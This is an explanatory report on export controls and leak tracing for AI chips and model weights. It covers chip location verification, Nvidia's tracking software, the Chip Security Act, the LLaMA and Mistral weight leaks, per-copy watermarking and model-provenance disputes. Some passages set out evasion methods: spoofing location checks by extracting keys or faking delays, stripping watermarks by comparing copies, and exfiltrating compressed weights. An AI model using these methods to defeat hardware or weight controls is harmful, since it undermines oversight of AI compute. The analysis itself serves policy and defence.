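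Researchers have also built a rough prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips, using the chips' own keys. According to Transformer, it used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier could rent many of the machines it needs. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from a Washington think tank, judged delay-based schemes the most promising kind. It estimated that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. That annual total is roughly the customs value of the chips in one to four racks like the one in Shanghai.

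The strict way for a verifier to combine several landmarks is to draw a circle around each one and accept only locations inside all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) instead suggests using past delays to work out which location best fits the new ones. This is more precise when everyone is honest, since it allows for the usual detours in the network. It is less safe against a dishonest owner, who can add different delays for different landmarks to move the best fit to a location of their choice.

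### Slack in honest replies

The time a chip in Taipei takes to reply to a verifier varies slightly. The verifier has to set its time limit above the slowest honest reply it wants to accept, so a smuggled chip that replies quickly can be farther away and still pass. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) calculates that each millisecond of slack in the limit allows about 100 kilometres of extra fibre. Much of the variation in current schemes arises because the reply passes through the owner's operating system, drivers and network card before it reaches the internet.

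One proposal is to build a mobile-phone radio into the same package as the AI chip, so that the chip replies directly to a nearby base station whose position the carrier knows. Ordinary 5G was unsuitable. In simulations, honest round trips took about 27 to 57 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every relayed reply only when the real chip was 2,000 kilometres away. With a 5G service designed for uses that need steady timing, such as remote surgery, the spread in round-trip times fell to 2.6 milliseconds and the distance needed to reject every relayed reply fell to 300 kilometres.

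That would be nearly good enough for Taipei, but no such chip exists. The simulation had one device in an otherwise empty cell, while a real site might have thousands. Every approved data centre would also need a private 5G cell run by a licensed carrier, and a chip designer would have to redesign its chip package.

The design would also stop a chip that failed its checks. Each successful check gives the chip a short lease, and the chip can compute only while its lease is valid, so cutting the radio link also stops it. An earlier design, PowerCATS, permanently erased a key after a failure. Rajaraman and colleagues rejected this because even a well-chosen limit fails about one honest reply in a thousand, so hourly checks would permanently disable a typical honest chip within about six weeks. With leases, a failure only pauses the chip briefly. The verifier flags a chip only after nine failures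 in a thousand checks, which would happen to an honest chip about once in a million such runs.

### If the key leaves the chip

The method assumes that only the real chip can produce its signature. If a smuggler extracted the chip's secret key, a cheap computer in Singapore with a copy of the key could answer every challenge within a few milliseconds, and the check would place the chip in Singapore while it was working in Shanghai.

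Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design the system that holds these keys to withstand sophisticated attacks by someone with physical access. Laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser microscopes might be able to read a key out of the silicon. This would probably not be worth the expense for a single accelerator, but it could be if someone found a shortcut that worked on thousands. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key, which would make location checks more trustworthy, but only on future chips.

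Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. In their test, processing units inside the chip repeatedly race to add one to a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach the counter, so that order forms a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The landmark sends a new starting number each time to change the pattern, so a recording of an earlier pattern is useless. The manufacturer would have to record a set of patterns for each chip before selling it.

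A test of this method on 24 rented H200 chips used ten runs for each of two starting numbers. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent. With so few chips tested, nobody knows whether the patterns would still be distinct among a million, or whether they stay the same as a chip ages and heats up.

Timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the difference in signal delay between Singapore and Shanghai is 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could hide that difference by making the calculation 1.3 percent faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip. The researchers acknowledge this risk. Until the running time falls to a few milliseconds, fingerprints will be better at confirming which chip answered than where it is.

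### When a chip does not answer

Avellar and Grunewald stress that timing checks start only once a chip is running and connected, so the checks miss diversion during shipping and storage. Chips also fail to respond for legitimate reasons. Some are broken, some are waiting for a building to get power, and some run on networks that their owners have disconnected from the internet for security.

A chip that stops responding is therefore a reason to inspect but not proof of diversion, though the number of chips that stop responding can point to it. One American computing centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If it sent 500 to China and reported them all as broken within a year, its failure rate would be more than ten times as high.

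To make this work, a rule would need a deadline, such as requiring every chip to respond within 60 days of delivery and monthly after that. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, a deadline would have forced the buyer to connect thousands of machines it no longer had or keep inventing reasons for the delay.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a physical check for suspicious cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owner to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Owners already swap out faulty chips, and the bureau could lend replacements. A smuggler might have time to fly a chip back, since a flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes under six hours, but would first have to find the right chip in somebody else's data centre, remove it and get it through customs. Several such requests would make smuggling much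 less attractive.

Timing checks would also reveal less about customers than these visits and returns do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that contact a landmark themselves, possibly without giving their identity, and report only that they are in a permitted area. A chip could also deliberately delay its own messages so that the measurement confirmed only which country the chip was in.

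### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it was building software to help data-centre operators monitor their chips. Operators install the software, which reports the chips' health and inventory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that the software also times messages to Nvidia's servers and can locate a chip about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation services, which usually identify the right country but often the wrong city. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, the software was to start with Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features, while Nvidia looked at options for older chips.

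At first, customers could choose whether to use the software, which made it nearly useless against smuggling. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator who installs it can also switch it off or remove it.

On 30 November 2026, while the Shanghai rack was in the news, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt the software, which it calls Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for American government audits.

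When the software is a condition, a neocloud that stops the signal by removing it has broken its agreement with Nvidia, whether or not it has moved any chips, and Nvidia can refuse further sales. This is probably the most useful part of the plan, since it needs no new hardware or law.

Nvidia's location check will work only if the company compares the chips that report in with a full list of those its partners delivered. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's purchases may have been 50,000 chips too low, and the software would not flag unlisted chips that failed to report in. The reported rule applies to neoclouds, so a smuggler could avoid it by posing as a manufacturer or a university buying servers for its own use. Nvidia would also be checking customers whose orders it wants to keep, a conflict of interest that independent auditors would not have.

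### The Chip Security Act, from one version to the next

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the Chip Security Act in the House from its introduction on 15 May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

The original U.S. House bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips carry "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before anyone exported them, re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country. Exporters would also have had to report any chips they learned had been diverted.

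Later drafts gave the department more time and more choice. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed four kinds of mechanism: periodic on-site audits; regular certification by an American company that it still controlled its chips, if the department accepted that this control was secure; timed signals to a landmark, which the draft calls "ping-based location verification"; and anything else the department approved. An amendment of 29 August, in another House Rules Committee document, extended the deadline to a year.

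The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. Under the main clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the department must require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable. The clause no longer requires location verification as such.

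| Version | Deadline | What the Commerce Department would have to require |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification on the chip before export |
| Draft, July 2025 | Not comparable | Audits, certification by American firms, timed signals or another approved method |
| Amendment, August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification |
| Committee version, March 2026 | One year | A mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted the chip; audits count |
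| Defence bill, as reported in December 2026 | Text unpublished on 4 December | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |

Under the committee's text, officials could comply by sending auditors to count servers, without ever timing a signal. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and that owners who know the date can prepare, as the buyer's side allegedly did in the Supermicro case. The quoted words don't forbid unannounced visits, so the department could still order them. The government could also act well before the year was up, although the history of export controls gives little reason to expect it.

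In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report carried by Senator Banks's office, said that the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, would include the Chip Security Act. It would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of the machines that make chips. Joining the defence bill is a faster route than passing the Chip Security Act on its own. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that gets into the final text is very likely to become law.

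The White House opposed the three bills, as Semafor reported in August, even though its own AI plan of July 2025 had recommended exploring location checks. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported a day later that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed and that they expected to release the package within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. Until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can know how long the deadline is or whether the department may choose audits alone.

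### Feasible for whom?

Companies and lawmakers have argued for a year and a half about whether the technology exists. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's own people had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to that outlet's request for comment.

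Foster sponsored the bill, so he has an interest in this version of events, but other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia has since announced that it will require such software from some of its customers, which suggests that the software works.

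Both sides can be right because they mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia can clearly estimate where a cooperative customer's chips are. Nobody has shown that the method works against a rich smuggler with a laboratory and a private cable, at hundreds of sites for years, but it doesn't have to for the law to be useful. A check that forced smugglers to extract a key from every chip would be worth having even if a few of them succeeded. Avellar and Grunewald judge such mechanisms by whether they make evasion more expensive.

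The industry's strongest practical complaint was about time. Trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to ask for a full technical review before any mandate, and others pointed out that a major chip redesign takes two or three years. Supporters replied that the necessary key is already in the chips. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a firmware update could take as little as six months. The one-year deadline in later versions is a reasonable compromise if the department chooses to time signals using existing chips, but it would be far too short for a design like Rajaraman and colleagues' radio.

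The trade groups also wanted the technology validated at global scale before the act took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because no one can test a system at that scale without deploying it. A phased start in a few countries would avoid this problem, and Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are the obvious candidates because smugglers have bought chips there.

The deeper worry is that tracking could hurt sales. In 2025 the Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips, and the tracking bill seems to have fed their suspicion. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or back doors, and that building in either would be a bad idea. Transformer points out that timing a signed reply requires neither. None of the mechanisms in the July 2025 draft would disable a chip, and a landmark that only receives signatures cannot read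 the data the chip is processing.

Foreign customers may still worry that a mandate requiring a location check could later require a lease like the one in the 5G design. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might prefer not to depend on Washington's restraint. If enough buyers felt this way, the rule could help Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, win customers abroad. For now, Huawei's chips are well behind Nvidia's in quality and supply, which limits how many buyers can switch.

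The sponsors predict the opposite. In the Senate bill's findings, they argue that better detection would let the United States relax some controls and approve larger shipments to friendly countries. This is plausible for places such as Malaysia, where the fear of onward smuggling is a main reason for restrictions. It does not apply to sales to China itself, which would remain restricted however well the checks worked. There is little evidence on either prediction, and the best test will be whether overseas cloud companies accept Nvidia's new condition or start buying elsewhere.

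The debate is no longer about whether smuggling happens. In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### Hidden trackers and paid tips

Two other tools can help between the factory and the data centre, where timing checks don't work. One is a tracker in the shipment. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in the packaging of some server shipments they thought likely to go to China, and sometimes inside the servers themselves.

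A hidden tracker needs no help from the buyer and no change to the chip. Like a tracker on a crate of missiles, it has to work for only a few weeks. If a crate of chips bound for Malaysia turns up at a port in southern China, investigators find out within hours and know which buyer signed for it.

But officials can fit trackers to only a small share of shipments, and thieves can search for them, as Reuters found resellers in China already did. Repacking goods in plain boxes, as the logistics company allegedly did with the Supermicro servers, removes any tracker in the original packaging. If officials let a tracked shipment continue so that they can find the people behind it, they may lose the goods, as agents in Operation Fast and Furious lost most of the guns.

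The other tool is paying informants. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Under the bill, anyone whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Fines would pay for the rewards, and the bill would protect informants from retaliation. It is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The House still had to pass it.

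Paying for information suits chip smuggling because a diversion on the scale of the Supermicro case involves warehouse workers, drivers, accountants and brokers, any of whom could earn more from one tip than from years of wages. The reward on a $100 million fine would be $10 million to $30 million. In 2024, five people involved in smuggling described their methods to a journalist without being offered a reward.

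The reward depends on what the government collects, though, and many smugglers work through shell companies that vanish with the money. A tip about an American firm with assets to seize could therefore earn far more than an equally good tip about a trading company in Hong Kong, which might earn nothing. The bill also excludes known criminals from the rewards, which may rule out some of the people who know most. Officials could make the rewards more effective by paying a modest fixed sum for any tip that leads them to smuggled hardware, regardless of any fine collected.

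### Old chips, gaming cards and rented computers

All of these measures come too late for chips that are already gone. If Congress passes the defence bill in December 2026 with the committee's one-year deadline, the department could wait until the end of 2027 to require anything. Megaspeed alone imported more than 17,000 Blackwell chips in one month of 2025.

A chip that left the United States before the rule could still come under it later, because the committee's text covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An honest Malaysian company that resold its H100s in 2028 would have to ensure they could pass whatever check the department had chosen. But the owner of an H100 that has been running in Shanghai since 2024 will not install firmware that would reveal its location. No location rule will help find the chips already smuggled into China, which Epoch AI's median estimate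 puts at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

Some restricted chips may never be able to take part in location checks. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian business, Earthmade Computer, over an alleged scheme to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the servers contained RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 chips as well as H100s. Nvidia sells the RTX models mainly for gaming, and Alpay and Alpay explain that these consumer chips don't give users the signed attestation that data-centre chips do. They tested an alternative that measures tiny timing differences within the chip. It distinguished one RTX 5090 from a chip of a different model with perfect accuracy, a much easier task than telling two RTX 5090s apart.

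A Chinese AI company can use Nvidia chips without smuggling them, by renting them in a Malaysian data centre and using them over the internet. The chips stay where the licence says they should be, they respond to a landmark server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, and the software reports no problems with the fleet. They would pass every location check while a company that could not lawfully buy them trained a model on them.

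American export rules control the movement of hardware, and Avellar and Grunewald treat controls on cloud access as a future possibility. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act includes language aimed at Chinese firms that use advanced chips remotely. The act would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If location checks work well and remote access stays lawful, renting chips will become the obvious substitute for smuggling them, and it is also cheaper and safer for the customer.

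Checking who rents chips requires different records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors examine how much computing capacity a cloud company has sold to each customer. They rate this as moderately effective, and more effective than comparing a customer's stated purpose with its known line of business. A barred user can rent through a front company and connect from a third country, much as smugglers buy arms through front companies. But training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so a newly founded company that suddenly rents that many ought to stand out in the cloud company's accounts. The cloud company would have to look for such customers, though, and finding one could mean turning away some of its best business.

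## The leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model

Location checks suit chips because a chip is in one place at a time. Anyone who obtains model weights can copy them to thousands of computers, so a developer that loses control of them can at best find out whose copy leaked. Meta could probably have found this out after its LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, because the leaker left a personal download link among the files. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. He mentioned that the copy had a watermark but did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

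### A download link left in the torrent

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, in February 2023. It approved researchers from universities, governments, civil society and industry case by case, and sent each of them a download link for the weights. The licence barred commercial use.

About a week after Meta began taking applications, a user called llamanon posted some of the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. Everyone who downloads a torrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Somebody then proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

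Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, looked through the torrent's half-downloaded files and found a working link to Meta's own servers, which Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser publicised the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours, but a server in Chicago needed only 98 minutes to fetch all 235 gigabytes, according to shawwn's *llama-dl*, the page where Presser shared his download script. After Meta closed the link, Presser took about 90 minutes to copy the files to a storage service that charged nothing for downloads, and he changed the script to download from there.

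Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by checking the link against its list of the links it had sent. This is very plausible, since a personal link can't control access unless the sender knows who got it. The link would identify an approved applicant, though someone else might have used that person's account.

The leaker's identifier was probably the download link. Analytics India Magazine reported that it was in the model itself, but Presser's account is more specific. Some evidence also suggests that the weights had no personal mark. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher, compared the leaked model with the official one and found that they matched. If he had obtained the official files through his own link, and the match was exact, Meta had given both recipients the same weights. Presser also found that the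 torrent's files were identical to those on Meta's server, but he used the leaker's link, so his check could not have revealed a difference between recipients.

The leaker could therefore have removed the only known identifying mark by deleting one small file. Investigators had a similar problem with Islamic State's cartridges, whose lot numbers were usually on the box.

Meta declined to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source, and said only that some people had tried to "circumvent the approval process". Nobody seems to have publicly named the leaker since.

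### What the takedown notices achieved

Meta soon began asking websites to remove the model. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, relayed one such request and warned users not to upload the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

On 20 March an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's project. GitHub removed the project and other users' copies of it, 403 projects in all. But these contained a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. The torrent had been circulating for more than two weeks, and a notice to GitHub could not affect it. Lawyers still disagree about whether copyright protects numbers that a training program produces.

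The notices probably had some effect on companies by clearly warning them that they lacked permission to use the model. The notices would not have stopped anyone willing to ignore a licence.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, how it had protected the weights and how it was tracking their spread, but not who had leaked the weights. The senators argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread because it had given complete copies to outsiders. No reply from Meta appears to be public.

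Meta defended its approach of sharing models with researchers, and in July 2023 it let the public download the next version, Llama 2. After that it had little reason to pursue whoever leaked the first. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, worried about the effect on other researchers, and told The Verge that such leaks make companies less willing to share their models.

### A customer's copy of a Mistral model

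Around 28 January 2024, a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b, and an anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day, according to VentureBeat. The files were quantised, meaning they stored each weight with fewer digits so that the model would run on cheaper machines. The page specified Mistral's prompt format, and some people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

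Users also compared the model's test scores with those of Mistral's models. According to a post that the software company Second State reproduced, one user ranked it just behind Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as an online service. The scores and the prompt format were weak evidence, because unrelated models can score alike and anyone can copy a format. But they led people to ask Mistral about the model.

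On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". He said Mistral had built it by retraining Llama 2. A statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) later confirmed that miqu's weights are related to Llama 2's, but it did not help identify whose copy had leaked.

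Mensch did not say what the watermark was or how Mistral had used it. A mark shared by every customer's copy could only have confirmed that the file was Mistral's, while a different mark for each customer could have identified the customer. Neither kind would have shown that an employee was responsible. Mistral must have learned that another way, perhaps from the customer's own inquiry or a confession, and the watermark quite possibly contributed nothing.

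Mistral explained the leak about three days after the files appeared, while Bulgaria took almost five weeks to answer the trace request about the Ramadi missile. Mistral held its own customer records and did not have to wait for a foreign government.

Mistral responded mildly to the result. It seemed to have no plans to get the files removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch instead proposed an edit to the model's page with the comment "Might consider attribution". The files were still on that page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, about ten months later. The model was old, Mistral said it had shared it "quite openly", and the leak had brought the company a lot of favourable attention. A developer that lost its best model would presumably react differently, but it would have no better way to get the copies back.

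### A different mark for each recipient

A developer can make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. It could secretly pick a million of the model's weights and, for each recipient, randomly raise or lower each one, with equal odds, by a tiny fixed amount. The changes would be too small to noticeably affect the model's answers, and the developer would record which pattern each recipient got.

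If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and compares what is left with each pattern on the list. Rounding or further training will have altered the weights too, which adds noise. Measured in standard deviations above what chance would produce, the match is

score = (size of the mark ÷ size of the noise) × √(number of marked weights)

If the noise is 100 times as large as the mark, the right recipient scores about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. An innocent recipient will practically never score that high.

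Meta could have added such a scheme to its system of personal links. A million weights at two bytes each take up only two megabytes, so Meta could have kept one master copy and changed those weights during each download.

Recipients can remove some of the marks by comparing copies. Two recipients' weights will differ at about half a million places, wherever their coin tosses came out differently. If they replace each of these weights with the midpoint of their two values, they restore the original weight and erase the mark. They cannot see the marks where their tosses agreed. Each further copy halves the number of marks that stay hidden, and the score falls in proportion.

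| Copies compared | Marks exposed | Score of each culprit | Innocent recipients, out of 1,000, likely to score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10 | None |
| 2 | 50% | 5 | Almost certainly none |
| 3 | 75% | 2.5 | About 6 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 1.25 | About 106 |

Two conspirators would still be easy to identify, but four would be indistinguishable from other recipients. The developer can respond by marking more weights, and with 16 million marked, four conspirators would each score 5 again. But each additional conspirator quadruples the number needed, and for ten it would be about 66 billion, nearly every weight in a model the size of miqu. Better-designed patterns need far fewer marks against large groups. The simple version is probably good enough for a developer with a dozen business customers who have no reason to cooperate, but much weaker for one that sends its model to thousands of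 researchers.

Like an import mark on a rifle, a mark of this kind identifies the last lawful holder but not how the copy got out. The leaker could be the customer's employee, a contractor or a hacker who broke into the customer's network. To find out, the customer has to check its own records of who opened the file, and it may not want to know. The customer could also blame the developer, because the developer has the list of patterns and could produce a copy with any customer's mark. A mark alone would therefore be weak evidence in court.

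Marking customers' copies also does not help if a thief takes the developer's master copy, which was never sent to anyone. A developer that runs its model in several data centres could mark each site's copy differently, which would at least show investigators where to start looking.

### Thefts that nobody sees

No laboratory or prosecutor appears to have publicly confirmed a leak or theft of model weights in 2025 or 2026, though some reported security breaches at leading AI companies came close. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online chat had been using Anthropic's Mythos model without permission. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed where to find the model from details in an earlier leak. The group reportedly had access to a running model, which a company can cut off, but a company cannot cut off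 access to a copy of the weights.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights. That statement is reassuring to the extent that OpenAI's logs cover every way of reaching the weights.

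A company may also not disclose a breach to the public. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The public learned of it from press reports the next year. A company could decide not to announce a theft of weights for the same reason.

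A developer might not know that its model has been copied, since copying leaves the original files in place. Anyone could see the Meta and Mistral leaks because the leakers had published the files, and people who want to share a model have to reveal that they have it.

Someone who steals a model to get ahead of competitors has an incentive to keep it secret, since publishing it would give the advantage away. An intelligence agency could run stolen weights on its own computers to write software or sort through documents, and outsiders would have nothing to examine. Using weapons, by contrast, tends to expose them, as happened with the Ramadi missile and the Russian drones.

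The two known leaks are therefore a poor guide to how often people steal weights.

If the thief never publishes, the first evidence has to come from the developer's own systems or from someone who talks. A developer can look for unusually large transfers out of its network, but a smaller transfer is easier to miss. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who compress the weights before sneaking them out. An informant may come forward only years later, and by then a developer that deletes its access logs after 90 days would have no way to check the story.

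## Showing that one model was copied from another

Mistral's head confirmed within days that the miqu files were his company's. Copying is harder to show when a developer publishes a model as original work and denies that it came from anyone else. If the copier has trained the model further, outsiders have to look for similarities that chance cannot explain. They did this in the disputes over Llama3-V in 2024 and Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE in 2025. In both cases the original developers had already released their weights publicly, so people argued about credit and honesty, not theft. The same methods would work on a stolen model republished under a new name.

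### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

On 29 May 2024, three developers announced Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma were computer science students at Stanford, and Mustafa Aljadery was a graduate of the University of Southern California. The model reached the top five on Hugging Face's trending list, according to ScheerPost's *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (2024).

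Chinese internet users soon noticed how closely the Stanford team's model resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing start-up ModelBest had built. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the two models had the same structure and configuration file. Some likeness was to be expected, since both teams had started from Meta's Llama 3. Convincing evidence of copying had to come from something that neither team could have got from Llama 3.

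China Daily reported that ModelBest had confirmed that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of ModelBest, said his team had scanned the slips, annotated them word by word and never published the data. According to SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, he also said that Llama3-V made the same errors as ModelBest's model.

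Shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because two teams can independently teach a model to read a character correctly. Suppose each difficult character has ten equally likely wrong readings. Two unrelated models that both misread a character will give the same wrong reading one time in ten, and if they both misread eight such characters, they will agree on all eight one time in 100 million. Coincidental agreement is more likely than this in practice, because some characters look so alike that most models would confuse them.

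The slips don't show how the ability got into Llama3-V. Its developers could have copied MiniCPM's weights or trained their own model on MiniCPM's answers, and Llama3-V would have picked up the errors either way. The matching configuration file makes copying more likely. IT Services Circle's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, a reposted blog article, also mentions evidence that the weights were similar.

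On 2 June, Garg and Sharma admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. They apologised on X the next day and took the model down. They said that Aljadery had written the code and that they had lost contact with him. They apologised for not doing full due diligence, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024), but did not admit to copying weights. Nobody on the team defended the model as independent work, though, and the dispute effectively ended five days after the launch.

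### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that part of each layer is divided into many blocks and the model uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Huawei presented it as the first large model of this kind built entirely on its Ascend chips, so a claim that it came from elsewhere was especially damaging.

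On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted that claim on GitHub. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model by Alibaba, by copying its weights into a mixture of experts and continuing training.

Each layer of a language model has four large grids of numbers, called attention matrices, that control how the model relates one word to another. The group measured the spread of the numbers in each grid at every layer, which gave four curves per model. It then calculated the correlation between the curves of different models. A correlation of 1 means that two curves have the same shape, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

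For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. In a check on models with a known origin, the curves stayed very similar after Nvidia fine-tuned a Llama model and after Alibaba upcycled one of its own.

This evidence was suggestive but not conclusive. Correlations between different Qwen models reached 0.9, so two models trained with a similar recipe might approach Pangu's score without sharing any weights. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later tested the method on a larger collection of models in *Who Built This Model?*. It correctly gave high scores to models with a common base, but its scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same series. The HonestAGI paper also claimed that Huawei's engineers probably knew about the misconduct,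 which a correlation cannot show.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Critics had also found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's released code, zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the business site TMTPost. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and followed the licences. That adequately explains the notice, since a company can use Alibaba's code for running a model and still train its own weights. A former employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to a news digest, ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes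 back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

### Matching the channels

A month later, Zhang (2025), a Tsinghua researcher, published a much stricter test in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*. It compares the tables in which each model stores a row of numbers for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The columns are called channels. Training starts from random numbers, so the order of the channels is arbitrary, and channel 17 in one model has nothing to do with channel 17 in an unrelated one. A model built from another model's weights keeps that model's channel order.

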